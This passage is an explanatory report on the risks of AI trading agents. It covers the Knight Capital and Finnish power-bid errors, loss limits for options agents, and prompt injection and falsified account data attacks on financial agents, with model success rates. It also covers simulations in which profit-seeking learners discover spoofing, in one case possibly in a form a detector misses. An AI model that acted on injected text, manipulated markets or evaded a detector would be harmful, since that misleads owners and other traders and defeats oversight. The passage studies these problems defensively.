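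The router turned 212 parent orders into 4 million executions in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. It lost over $460 million closing these positions. The trades also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

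Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions build up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to any unfilled customer order. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing enforced it. If the unwanted positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that limit in about a second.

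Knight's systems reconciled in a sense, because they collected the mismatches in one place, but the router kept sending orders. The position limits for Knight's trading groups also excluded outstanding orders, which the safe count includes.

Staff then made things worse while trying to fix the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began running Power Peg as well. The router kept trading while staff diagnosed the fault. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

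Knight also had a warning the year before, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

### The Finnish electricity bid of November 2023

Knight's software repeated orders that had once been correct. In Finland, a trader sent a bid that was wrong from the start, and the auction processed it as its rules required.

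On 23 November 2023, Kinect Energy, a small energy trading company, submitted a bid to the power exchange Nord Pool that oversold electricity for delivery in Finland the next day. Nord Pool's *Regarding market results in Finland for the delivery day 24.11.2023* (2023) reported that the excess averaged 5,787 megawatts (MW) in every hour. Finland was consuming about 11,000 MW at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Error Causes Huge Plunge in Finnish Power Prices* (2023).

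Kinect later explained the error to the Finnish regulator, and the Finnish news site MTV Uutiset reported its account. A human error had multiplied the forecast for a wind farm by a thousand, and the stand-in trading that day didn't know about the mistake. Kinect had meant to buy electricity. The published version leaves out how the error arose, but a director at the Finnish energy industry's association wondered whether someone had confused kilowatts with megawatts, which would produce an error of that size.

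The Finnish government told other EU countries about the consequences in the Council of the European Union's *Nordpool day-ahead market incident on 23 November 2023* (2023). Kinect had offered the power at −€500 per MWh, the lowest price the auction allowed. A negative price means the seller pays the buyer. The offer pushed other producers out of the auction, and the Finnish price was −€500 for ten hours. It averaged about −€203 for the day, compared with about €35 across the Nordic region.

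These figures explain most of Kinect's reported loss of about €50 million. Kinect had sold about 139,000 MWh that it didn't have, and at the average price it paid buyers around €28 million to take this electricity. It then had to buy replacement power in the intraday market, which trades closer to delivery. Offers there were around €70 to €80 per MWh, which would add about €10 million. The estimate is rough because the quantity and price varied from hour to hour.

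Nord Pool did check bids for plausibility. According to the Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority's *Request for information* (2023), Nord Pool had told regulators that June that it compared bids with those from earlier days. In Montel's podcast *Finland's Black Friday*, a journalist relayed the explanation of Nord Pool's chief executive that the system had marked the bid with a red alarm, but nobody at Nord Pool noticed in time to keep it out of the auction. The software went ahead despite the warning, as Knight's had after sending its e-mails.

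After the prices were published, Finland's grid operator, Fingrid, asked for the auction to be rerun, but one of its managers told Montel that no process for this existed. Nord Pool's auction was part of the common European calculation, so a new Finnish result could have changed prices and flows elsewhere. *Bidding error sees Finnish day-ahead power price tumble* quotes a Nord Pool spokesperson as saying it was up to the participant to resolve the issue.

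In *Elspot price calculation for 27 October 2010* (2011), Nord Pool had similarly stated that participants are responsible for correct bids, after technical problems led the power company Statkraft to sell about 4,000 MW too much. In *Conclusion of inquiry following bid error in Finland* (2024), the Norwegian Energy Regulatory Authority found that Nord Pool had not breached its obligations as a market operator in 2023. A separate Finnish investigation was still open at that point.

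The false price encouraged producers to shut down and households to use more electricity. In *Electricity trading error results in exceptionally low prices* (2023), the grid operator Fingrid asked producers to return through the intraday market and hoped that consumers would behave as on a normal Friday. Producers stayed available and Kinect bought back nearly all the power it owed, but Finnish consumption reached its highest level of the year.

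Accounts differ on how close Finland came to a shortage. The government wrote that the country could have faced a huge deficit if producers had shut down or Kinect had walked away. Fingrid's manager told Montel's podcast that she hadn't been very worried about having enough power, because the plants still existed. She was more concerned that the auction result, which normally serves as the starting plan for the next day, was useless. An analyst on the same podcast thought it was pure luck that the mistake was a sale, since an equally large purchase would have pushed prices up.

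Correcting an erroneous order can also break the law. Nord Pool's *Erroneous orders* (2025), guidance on EU energy trading, advises firms to consider whether news of an error would significantly move prices. If it would, the firm must publish it, and trading on it beforehand could count as insider trading. An agent that discovers it has sold 500 MW too much and starts buying it back without first publishing the error may therefore break the law. The Dutch regulator ACM adds that an erroneous order that sends a misleading signal can count as market manipulation, even if nobody intended it.

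EU law also requires firms that trade wholesale energy with algorithms to have controls that prevent erroneous orders, and to test and monitor their systems (Fingrid, 2025).

### What language models add

No language model caused the losses at Knight or Kinect, so neither case is evidence of how often such models make order errors. But language-model agents can fail in some additional ways because of how they work.

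A model can confuse units and still submit an order that looks valid. Suppose an owner wants options covering 200 shares, and the broker's order tool takes a number of contracts, each covering 100 shares. The correct entry is 2. If the model copies the 200 from its instructions, it orders options on 20,000 shares. The broker's software can confirm that 200 is a whole number in the right field, but it can't detect the error from the request alone.

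A model can also use a field name that the broker's tool doesn't recognise. Trader J in the earlier order book wanted 200 shares at no more than $10.03. Suppose J's model labels the limit "maximum price" when the tool calls it "limit price". A strict tool rejects the request, which does no harm. A lenient tool ignores the unfamiliar field and may send a market order, in which case J pays $10.05 for 150 of the shares. The model may then wrongly record that it bought within the limit, because its request included one.

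False beliefs about holdings are probably the most dangerous of these errors because they carry over into later orders. After a timeout, an agent might write "the order failed" in its notes without marking this as a guess. An hour later, with the notes in its context, it buys again, and its reasoning looks sensible to anyone who reads only the notes. An agent that shortens its memory to save space can also lose the original error message.

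Ordinary software should keep count of holdings and orders whose status is unknown, and give the model fresh figures from the broker before each decision. The same software should create the order identifiers. If the model invents a new identifier each time it calls the order tool, the exchange will treat its retries as new orders and fill them all. Each purchase the owner wants must keep the same identifier, however many times the model tries to make it.

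Language models may help with the opposite problem, warnings that nobody reads. A model could have read Knight's 97 e-mails as they arrived, or flagged a small company's offer of half of Finland's electricity. But Nord Pool already had an alarm for that, and a model's warning would be no improvement if nobody acted on it.

Backtests can easily miss these errors, because an agent never encounters a timeout in a simulation that fills every order immediately. A better test would use a simulated broker that fills some orders without replying and replies late to others. After each order, the tester would compare the position the agent reports with the broker's record, and count any shares the agent bought beyond what its owner asked for.

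## What the agent may do, how much it can lose, and who answers for it

An agent can track its orders perfectly and still send one its owner never allowed. The owner can recognise such an order only if they have already written down what the agent may do.

### Writing a mandate that software can check

A usable mandate specifies the account, which instruments the agent may trade, how many, when and in what combinations, the maximum loss, and when the agent must stop and ask a person. An instruction such as "Trade options carefully and don't lose too much" is too vague for anyone to decide whether a particular order is allowed. Suppose an owner expects a company's shares, now at $104, not to fall much over the next month, and lets an agent trade options on that view.

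| Term of the mandate | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruments | Options on this one company's shares |
| Quantity | At most two contracts of each option at a time |
| Time | Orders between 10:00 and 15:30, options that expire within 45 days, authority ending on 31 March |
| Permitted structures | Put spreads only (explained below), with both options in a single order |
| Maximum loss | $800 on everything open at once, $1,600 over the life of the mandate |
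| When to ask a person | Before any new order while another order's status is unknown, and before any trade in the two days before the company reports its results |

The two loss limits prevent different kinds of loss. An agent that never has more than $800 at risk could still lose $800 five times in a row, and only the second limit would stop it.

Ordinary software can check every term in the table. It couldn't check "ask if you are unsure", because that depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and a model that has confused contracts with shares would probably detect none. The mandate should also state what happens if the person doesn't reply. Doing nothing is usually safe for this account, but it isn't an option for the electricity retailer described earlier, whose mandate would need to include a fallback purchase.

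### The same market view at 25 times the risk

Wang and Saxena use a put spread to show that it isn't enough for an owner to check that the agent buys when it should buy and sells when it should sell.

A put is an option to sell 100 shares at a set price, called the strike. Whoever sells a put collects a premium and must buy the shares at the strike if the put's holder chooses to sell. An agent that expects the share price not to fall much can build a spread as follows.

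1. It sells a put with a strike of $100.
2. It buys a put with a strike of $95 and the same expiry date, as protection.
3. It keeps the difference between the two premiums, here $1 a share or $100 per contract.

If the price falls to $80, the agent must buy 100 shares at $100, but the put it bought lets it sell them at $95. It loses $500 on the shares and has already collected $100, so it is down $400. It loses no more than that if the price falls further. Without step 2, its loss would keep growing as the price fell.

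| Share price at expiry | Result with the protective put | Result without it |
|---|---|---|
| $105 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $80 | −$400 | −$1,900 |
| $0 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

Both positions reflect the same view of the market, so a test of whether the agent chose the right direction would score them equally, even though the maximum loss has risen from $400 to $9,900.

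The table follows Wang and Saxena in assuming that the agent collects $100 either way. In practice, an agent that skips the protective put also saves its price. If the put costs $60, every figure in the last column improves by $60 and the maximum loss is $9,840. People drop the protection because this saving makes the unprotected position earn more in every ordinary month. Wang and Saxena describe a fund whose human managers made the same bet by selling uncovered natural-gas options. In 2018, after the gas price jumped 18%, the fund told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

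Selling a call, which is an option to buy shares, is worse still if the seller doesn't own the shares. As with a short sale, the loss has no maximum because the share price can rise without limit.

An agent can correctly predict that a share will rise and still lose money by paying too much for an option on it. An option costs more when traders expect large price swings, and the size of swing built into its price is its implied volatility. Wang and Saxena calculate that if a buyer pays for a 30-day call at an implied volatility of 80% just before a company announcement, and implied volatility then drops to 25%, the call loses money unless the share rises by more than 8.7%. The buyer can't lose more than it paid for the option, so a maximum-loss limit won't catch this mistake unless that amount is over the limit.

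### Calculating the maximum loss

When all the options in a position expire on the same day, software can work out the maximum loss at expiry exactly. At a share price S, a put with strike K is worth max(K − S, 0) per share and a call is worth max(S − K, 0). The result of the whole position is

premium collected + 100 × (value of the options bought − value of the options sold).

Plotted against S, this result is made up of straight segments that meet only at the strikes. The worst result must therefore be at a price of zero, at a strike, or beyond the highest strike if the line slopes downwards there. For the spread, the software makes three checks.

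1. At a price of $0, the result is −$400.
2. At the strikes of $95 and $100, the results are −$400 and +$100.
3. Above $100, the result stays at +$100 however high the price goes, so the loss is limited.

The maximum loss is $400. If the protective put is missing, the first check gives −$9,900, so the order fails the $800 limit. The calculation doesn't require a forecast of the share price or a judgement about why the agent wants the trade.

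If a broker sends the two puts to the market separately, though, the sold put can fill first and leave the account exposed, much like the agent whose sale and purchase did not fill together at the New York open. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend that brokers calculate the loss on each option alone as well as on the whole order. Applied literally, their test would reject the spread that this mandate permits, because the sold put alone can lose $9,900. The mandate avoids this by requiring a single order for both options, so the agent can't end up with only one of them. The agent needs the same care when closing the spread, because selling the protective put before closing the other one would leave it exposed again.

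### What 26 options agents can do

Wang and Saxena examined how many existing systems have such limits. They screened 765 GitHub projects to find the 215 mentioned earlier, then scored 26 systems in detail: eight broker-run interfaces, two academic systems, seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine less popular projects chosen to show a range of designs.

They looked for 18 safeguards in each system, seven against honest mistakes and eleven against attackers. A safeguard got a full score only if something outside the model enforced it. Instructions in the model's prompt, settings that are off by default, and checks that the agent can pass by itself got partial scores.

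| | Broker interfaces | Open source, 20 stars or more | Open source, fewer stars | Academic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems scored | 8 | 7 | 9 | 2 | 26 |
| Can place orders | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 22 |
| Can trade with no mandatory human step | 6 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| Can reach unlimited loss | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 13 |
| Enforce a limit on orders outside the model | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| Authenticate text sources or cross-check market data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

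The count of 10 systems with an outside limit overstates how common such limits are, because six of the 10 come from the group that Wang and Saxena picked for variety. Among the broker interfaces and the more popular projects, only 4 of 15 have one.

Most of these limits also don't cap the possible loss. A cap of ten contracts, for example, still lets an agent sell one uncovered call, which can lose an unlimited amount. Four of the 13 systems that can incur unlimited losses do cap order size. Only 4 of the 22 systems that can place orders calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before an order is placed.

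Three broker interfaces, from OKX, Public and Webull, allow uncovered selling with no approval step and no limit outside the model. Webull's developers wrote limits on quantity and value, but the code that checks option orders never calls them. The two best-guarded systems in the study each had eight fully enforced safeguards, but they had zero and three stars on GitHub.

These scores describe what documents and published code allow. They don't measure how often agents lose money, and Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss from an autonomous options agent. A broker may have undocumented safeguards, or may have switched off documented ones. One person scored the first systems, a language model helped score the rest, and the study reports no measure of agreement between scorers. It also doesn't cover trading firms' private systems.

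Whether an agent can lose an unlimited amount also depends on its owner's account. Several interfaces give the agent the same permissions the broker has given its owner, so if the owner isn't allowed to sell uncovered options, the agent can't lose money that way. The broker Alpaca doesn't let any customer sell uncovered options. The same agent code can therefore have a limited possible loss at one broker and an unlimited one at another, so choosing the broker and account level is one of the most useful safety decisions an owner can make.

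### Hostile text in news and tool replies

The last row of the table matters because an agent acts on text that strangers can write. A news story or a tool's reply can contain instructions that the model mistakes for its owner's, an attack known as prompt injection. It can also contain false figures, such as an understated maximum loss, or be accurate but so one-sided that the model undervalues protection. A filter for false statements and hidden commands won't catch text that is accurate but one-sided. The loss calculation still works because it depends only on the order itself.

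Wang and Saxena collect results from earlier attacks on agents that trade shares. In one experiment, fabricated news cut an agent's return from 11.59% to 5.26%. In another, tampering with the information an agent received about its own account turned a gain of 0.91% into a loss of 61.02%. A measure of how much of its capital the agent had committed rose from about 21% to 647%. The two experiments used different agents, so they don't prove that false account data is more dangerous than false news. But an agent that believes it holds less than it does will keep buying, as Knight's router did, and an attacker can cause this without inventing a persuasive story.

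*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of financial agents under attack, covering lending, insurance, payments and other business as well as securities. It has 31 simulated workplaces based on real regulatory cases, with 107 weaknesses for an attacker to exploit. Agents could change records in a working database, and an attack counted as successful only if it produced the forbidden change. Eight attack techniques against each weakness gave 856 attacks. The results for five of the ten models follow.

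| Model | Successful attacks, all areas | Successful attacks, securities and investment | Weaknesses that at least one technique exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 53.7% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 52.2% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 22.8% | 55.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 7.4% | 2.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 6.7% | 2.9% | 26.2% |

The last column matters most for an agent that runs all day, because attackers can try again. Haiku resisted more than 93% of individual attacks, but for about a quarter of the weaknesses, at least one of the eight techniques worked. Separate models that screened for attacks didn't solve the problem, because those that caught more attacks also raised more false alarms.

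Newer models have replaced most of those tested, so the large differences between models are more informative than any single rate. The securities figures rest on five scenarios and 136 attacks, so 2.9% is four successes. Those scenarios concern misconduct such as insider trading and market manipulation, and they show that some models will break a firm's rules when someone pressures them. Changing an options order through a news story is a related but different problem.

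### What a person can check before approving an order

One possible remedy is to require a person to approve each order. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the FCA, describes five roles for people as AI becomes more autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An approver authorises actions the AI has prepared, while an observer watches the results of actions the AI takes within agreed limits.

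How much an approver can achieve depends on the order ticket, the summary of the order that the broker displays.

| Question | Can the person answer it from the ticket? |
|---|---|
| Is this the right company, and 2 contracts instead of 200? | Yes |
| Is the price limit close to the market? | Yes, with a current quote |
| Is the protective put missing? | Only if they know that there should be one |
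| Is the agent's figure for implied volatility correct? | No, because checking it takes a pricing model |
| Did a false or one-sided story prompt the order? | No |
| What is the most the account could lose? | Only if the broker calculates and shows it |

Approval thus protects well against the unit errors of the previous section but poorly against a missing put, because the unprotected sale looks like a routine order that pays the customer a premium. Two of the broker interfaces that Wang and Saxena scored, from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation, require the customer to approve every order, yet both still allow unlimited losses.

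Some approval steps don't require a person. The broker tastytrade makes an agent do a trial run of each order and then submit a code from the trial within 60 seconds, but the same agent can do both. Robinhood skips its approval step if the customer asks. Even a person who does review orders has little reason to slow down for the next one after approving 199 sound ones. The FCA has asked firms for meaningful oversight instead of box-ticking, according to *AI in UK Financial Services*, National Law Review's account of the good-practice examples that the regulator published in October 2026.

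Wang and Saxena suggest a better form of approval. The broker would send the request through a channel that the agent can't control, tie the approval to the exact order so that the agent can't alter it afterwards, and show its own calculation of the maximum loss. The customer would then see "you could lose $9,900" beside an order meant to risk $400, and wouldn't need to understand put spreads to refuse it. This seems clearly worthwhile for unusual or large orders. For an agent that trades every few minutes, it is better to have software enforce the loss limit and to ask the person only about the cases specified in the mandate.

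### Who answers for the loss

If the agent sells the put without protection and the share falls to $80, the owner loses $1,900 instead of $400. Four parties could have prevented the extra $1,500 loss. The owner could have used an account that doesn't permit uncovered options. The developer could have built in a loss calculation. The broker could have rejected the order, and so could the firm with market access, whose connection carries orders to the exchange and which may be the broker itself or another company.

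The owner bears the loss first. Whether the owner can recover any of it depends on contracts and the country's laws, and an owner who downloaded free code may have no contract with its developer.

US regulators place specific duties on the two firms. The 2010 market-access rule under which the SEC fined Knight requires controls on credit, capital and erroneous orders. Wang and Saxena point out that those controls mostly limit size, so one unprotected put could pass them. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, also requires brokers to approve each customer for particular kinds of options trading. The approval depends on the customer's experience and finances, even when software will choose the trades. Wang and Saxena propose a separate approval level for the agent. If that level excluded uncovered options, it would remove the unlimited loss from six of the eight broker interfaces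 without any change to the agents' code.

Michael Selig, chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, has indicated that the agency may write rules for AI in trading and financial advice. Risk.net reported this in *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*, and added that the CFTC was already meeting firms that want to build AI models into trading-advice software and exchanges. Any such rules would have to settle whether an agent's supplier must register with the CFTC and who is liable for the agent's orders.

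In the UK, regulatory obligations stay with the firm that uses an agent and with its senior managers, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports. Buying the agent from someone else doesn't change this. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) notes that the regulator's examples cover tools from outside suppliers and tools embedded in other systems. National Law Review reports that some firms had nevertheless started using AI before deciding who was responsible for it, and that staff had no clear route for raising problems.

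Developers may have duties of their own. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026), the regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Some of these products may need authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as their functions grow.

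Private owners who rely on a general-purpose chatbot have the least protection. Mills reports that about 26% of UK adults trust such tools for financial advice, and that few realise they would have no formal route to compensation. According to Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that tools offering only general information fall outside regulation. An owner could paste a chatbot's general remarks about put spreads into an agent's instructions and lose money on the result, with no regulated adviser involved.

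### Agent identity and delegated authority

The FCA plans to fill part of this gap. In a speech on 19 October 2026, its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said the regulator would work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a trusted framework for agentic finance. Legal 500 lists the framework's four subjects as agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

Agent identity means knowing which agent sent an order and for whom. A name alone isn't enough, because a developer can replace the model behind an agent, and the new model may behave differently under the same name. Delegated authority is the power the owner has given the agent, including its limits and end date. The mandate in this section is one example, but a broker can act on it only if it arrives in a form the broker's software can read.

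Payments law has the same difficulty. UK rules from 2017 require a customer's explicit consent to start a payment, but how that applies to an agent acting by itself is an open question, according to Payment Expert (2026). Standing payment authorities, under which a customer agrees once to a series of payments, offer a partial model. The UK Treasury plans to consult on a framework for agent payments, which would cover legal liability and "Know Your Agent" identity checks, according to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026). GoCardless is a payments company with a commercial interest in the outcome.

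All of this is still a plan, and it leans towards consumers. Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* cautions that the review behind much of it doesn't address wholesale markets, where professional firms trade with each other. Rusu confirmed that existing rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses, which could help in both consumer and wholesale markets. If an agent sells an unprotected put and the share finishes at $105, its owner makes $100 and has no reason to complain, so only a search for near-misses would reveal the error.

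### What a signed authorisation proves

Identity and authority both rely on digital signatures. The signer's software uses a secret key to calculate a code from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the message hasn't changed and that the secret key produced the code. If an owner signed a mandate and the agent signed each order, the broker's software could check that each order was signed with that agent's key and stayed within the mandate.

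With such a check, the owner couldn't plausibly deny having set a limit of $800, and the broker couldn't claim to have received a different order. But the signature shows only that someone or something used the key, so if a thief copies the agent's key, the thief's orders carry valid signatures too.

A valid signature also doesn't show how the agent reached its decision. *SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a study of systems through which agents hire and pay one another, points out that text from the other party can sway an agent before it authorises anything. It adds that registering an agent's identity doesn't show that the agent can do the job it offers.

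Authorising a payment doesn't show that the buyer received what it paid for. Sun and colleagues examined 12 systems and standards for evidence that paid work had met the agreed requirements. Seven provided it only in part or under extra assumptions, and five didn't provide it at all. Three of those five, the payment protocols AP2, x402 and MPP, authorise payments without checking the work. This matters a great deal for an agent that bids on advertising space or a painting, but little for one that buys listed shares, since one share of a given class is as good as another.

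In the put example, the owner could lose $9,900 even if every signature were genuine and every check passed. If the owner signed a mandate whose only terms were "options on this company, at most two contracts", the agent could sign an order to sell one unprotected put, and the broker could verify both signatures.

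## Manipulation by agents told only to make a profit

A mandate can limit what an agent trades and how much it may lose without restricting how it makes money. One profitable method is market manipulation, which means moving a price artificially or giving other traders a false picture of supply and demand. In simulations, agents with no goal except profit have learned to manipulate markets, though their designers hadn't asked them to. That matters because much of the law against manipulation depends on intent.

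### Spoofing, layering, self-matching and pushing the close

Spoofing means placing orders one intends to cancel, so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Suppose the order book is as it was at the start, with buyers for 250 shares at $10.00 and 300 shares on offer at $10.02. K owns 100 shares and could sell them at once for $10.00 each. Instead, K offers them at $10.02 and then places an order to buy 800 shares at $10.00 that it doesn't want filled. Other traders see demand for 1,050 shares and a supply of 400, expect the price to rise, and buy everything on offer at $10.02. K then cancels its buy order, having made $2 more than it would have by selling at once. K risked ending up with 800 unwanted shares, because a large seller could have filled the buy order before K cancelled it.

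Layering is spoofing with several orders at different prices. *Autonomous Agents in Financial Markets* (Wellman, 2016) reproduces the UK regulator's record of a trader named Coscia, who bought and resold 17 lots (trading units) in about 0.6 seconds.

| Milliseconds | Coscia's orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | Offers to buy 17 lots at 115.86 |
| 23 to 231 | Shows sell orders for 122, 85 and 54 lots, each cheaper than the last |
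| 232 to 234 | Buys the 17 lots at 115.86 |
| 257 to 265 | Cancels all three sell orders |
| 294 | Offers to sell 17 lots at 115.88 |
| 316 to 550 | Shows buy orders for 99, 88 and 122 lots, each at a higher price than the last |
| 579 | Sells the 17 lots at 115.88 |
| 593 to 609 | Cancels all three buy orders |

A self-match is a trade in which the same account is both buyer and seller. Nobody's holdings change, but other traders see a price and a volume that look like real interest. A self-match can also happen by accident, for example when one owner runs two agents on the same account and one buys while the other sells.

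An agent can also push the closing price of a call auction. The auction worked through earlier cleared at $10.00. If an agent adds an order to buy 400 shares at up to $10.04, the clearing price becomes $10.04, at which 500 shares trade instead of the 400 that could trade at $10.00. If the shares are worth $10.00, the agent has overpaid by $16. But if it also holds a contract that pays according to the closing price of 10,000 shares, it gains $400 on that. The agent cancelled nothing and paid for every share, so a detector that looks for cancelled orders would miss it. (Bidding under several false identities is another trick, and whether it pays depends on the auction's rules.)

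### Why a cancelled order proves little

A market maker offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the difference between its two prices. When the market moves, it has to cancel its quotes and post new ones, or faster traders will trade against its outdated prices. Most of its orders may therefore never trade, even though it has not misled anyone.

Traders across the market commonly cancel orders. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measured orders for Apple shares on Nasdaq in April 2023. When buying and selling interest were roughly balanced, traders placed about seven buy limit orders each second and cancelled about six.

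A more useful test is whether the trader, when placing an order, expects to gain if it fills. A market maker does on average, but K doesn't.

An agent might learn that it sells more easily after showing a large buy order. If it has no notion of other traders, it can't be trying to deceive them. Cartea and colleagues define manipulation without referring to anyone's thoughts. In their model, an agent manipulates the market when it places a large order on the side opposite to the trade it wants, then places an order on the side it does want. They call this spoofing if the agent also does better when the large order stays unfilled.

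By that definition, the agent is spoofing. This seems right, because the traders who buy from it are misled as badly as K's buyers were. For a simple learning agent, an engineer can calculate the preference from the values the agent assigns to each outcome, which nobody can do with a human trader. But the preference doesn't settle every case. Cartea and colleagues also found agents that follow the same sequence and gain if the large order fills, because they then profit from both a purchase and a sale.

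### Why the order book can mislead

Spoofing pays only if other traders use the order book. Wang and Wellman, in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, built a simulated market in which they have good reason to, and Wang, Hoang and colleagues (2021), in *Spoofing the Limit Order Book*, extended it. The security has a true value r that changes over time by the rule

rₜ = κ·r̄ + (1−κ)·rₜ₋₁ + uₜ,

where r̄ is the long-run average, κ (between 0 and 1) is how strongly the value returns to it, and u is a random shock. (The value can't fall below zero.) Each trader gets only a noisy estimate of r. Other people's orders therefore carry information, since they reflect other estimates.

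Some traders in the model ignore the order book. Others use it to estimate the chance that an order at each price will fill, then pick the price with the highest expected gain. Suppose one of these traders values a share at $10.10. It estimates a 50% chance of buying at $10.00, for an expected gain of 5 cents, and a 60% chance at $10.02, for 4.8 cents, so it bids $10.00. A spoofer then places large buy orders near $10.00 that don't fill, and the trader lowers its estimate there to 40%. The expected gain from bidding $10.00 is now only 4 cents, so the trader bids $10.02, and the price rises.

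Wang and colleagues simulated hundreds of mixes of trading strategies and looked for those in which no trader would earn more by switching. In a range of markets without a spoofer, traders did better by learning from the order book. Prices also followed the true value more closely, and traders' total gains were higher. The researchers then added a spoofer that kept a large buy order just below the best one, which pushed prices in the intended direction. When the other traders could change strategy in response, fewer used the book, but some still did, so the spoofer could mislead them.

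Using the order book helps honest traders trade better, but it also exposes them to spoofing. If they all ignored the book, spoofing would stop, but prices would contain less information. Wang and colleagues tested hiding the best few prices on each side of the book and found that this helps only under certain market conditions.

Real traders do seem to respond to the book. Cartea and colleagues measure its imbalance as

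(shares wanted at the best buy price − shares on offer at the best sell price) ÷ (the sum of the two),

and call the book buy-heavy above 1/3. K's large order raised this figure from −0.23 to 0.45. For Apple, market orders to buy arrived three times as often in a buy-heavy book as in a balanced one. A sell order's chance of filling within a second was 19.1%, compared with 12.9%. These figures don't prove that a fake order would have the same effect, since a buy-heavy book usually reflects some real demand.

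### A trader that learned to spoof

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to model what encourages traders to spoof. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether an agent rewarded only for profit would discover spoofing by itself.

His simulated market had 500 traders who bid around a private valuation, 500 who compared the market price with their own valuation, and ten fast traders who predicted prices from the order book. The learning agent could buy at the market price, place a waiting buy order slightly below it, refresh or cancel that order, sell its shares, or do nothing. Its reward was its gain or loss on each sale, minus a small fee for every request to the exchange.

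The agent used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation:

value of an action = immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next situation,

where γ is a discount on future rewards. Placing a large buy order costs a small fee, so its immediate reward is slightly negative. But it often leads to a situation in which the agent can sell at a higher price. Over many trials, the value of that sale passes back to the buy order that preceded it. The agent never needs a concept of other traders or of what they believe.

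Byrd also trained a detector on sequences of 20 order actions, some from a trader he had programmed to spoof. A score near 1 from the detector means the orders look like spoofing. The last column leaves out the fastest of the book-reading traders.

| Trader tested | Its average daily profit | Detector score | Average daily result of each book-reading trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | $517 | 0.000 | −$1,654 |
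| Learner without waiting orders or cancellation | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 | −$158,853 |
| Learner with all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Learner with rewards reduced by the detector | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Learner with actions steered by the detector | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

The learner with all six actions earned about 150 times as much as the one that couldn't place waiting orders. It also had rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks happened when its spoofing orders filled by accident. The ten book-reading traders, including the fastest one, together lost about $7 million a day, more than a hundred times what the agent gained. Most of that money went to the other 1,000 traders, who weren't spoofing, so a spoofer's profit is a poor measure of the harm it does.

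To remedy this, Byrd used the detector during training. In one version, he multiplied the reward for a profitable sale by 1 minus the detector's score, so a $1,000 profit with a score of 0.9 counted as $100. In the other, the detector made suspicious actions less likely. Both versions received low detector scores, and Byrd concluded that these agents had learned to profit without spoofing.

The last column gives some reason for doubt, because the guided agents still earned about 40 times as much as the honest rules, while each book-reading trader lost about 50 times as much as it did with the honest rules. Perhaps the agents found a legitimate strategy that these traders handled badly. They may also have learned a milder manipulation that the detector didn't recognise, or spoofed only occasionally, which would keep the average score low. Byrd acknowledges that his method can inhibit only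 what the detector recognises.

Byrd's market also made spoofing fairly easy to discover, because he chose the size of the waiting orders and the simulated traders reacted to them in a fixed way. The mathematical results of Cartea and colleagues are more general. They consider a market maker that dislikes holding many shares and delegates its decisions to any algorithm that eventually finds the best strategy. If sell orders are more likely to fill than buy orders when the book is buy-heavy, and the reverse holds when it is sell-heavy, the algorithm will learn to manipulate for some degree of that dislike. The fill rates for Apple, Amazon and Intel all met both conditions.

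This proves that such a degree exists, but not that real market makers have it. The result also assumes that a large order reliably shifts the balance of the order book, though Cartea and colleagues show that it still holds with some uncertainty about that effect. Manipulation is no longer profitable if the gap between the best buy and sell prices shrinks to zero.

### Agents that pump a price together

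*AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein's paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, describes manipulation that doesn't require cancelled orders. Goldstein, Dou and Ji simulated a market with speculators who receive information about an asset's value and traders who buy because its price has been rising. The speculators used a form of Q-learning that plans ahead instead of only reacting to past results.

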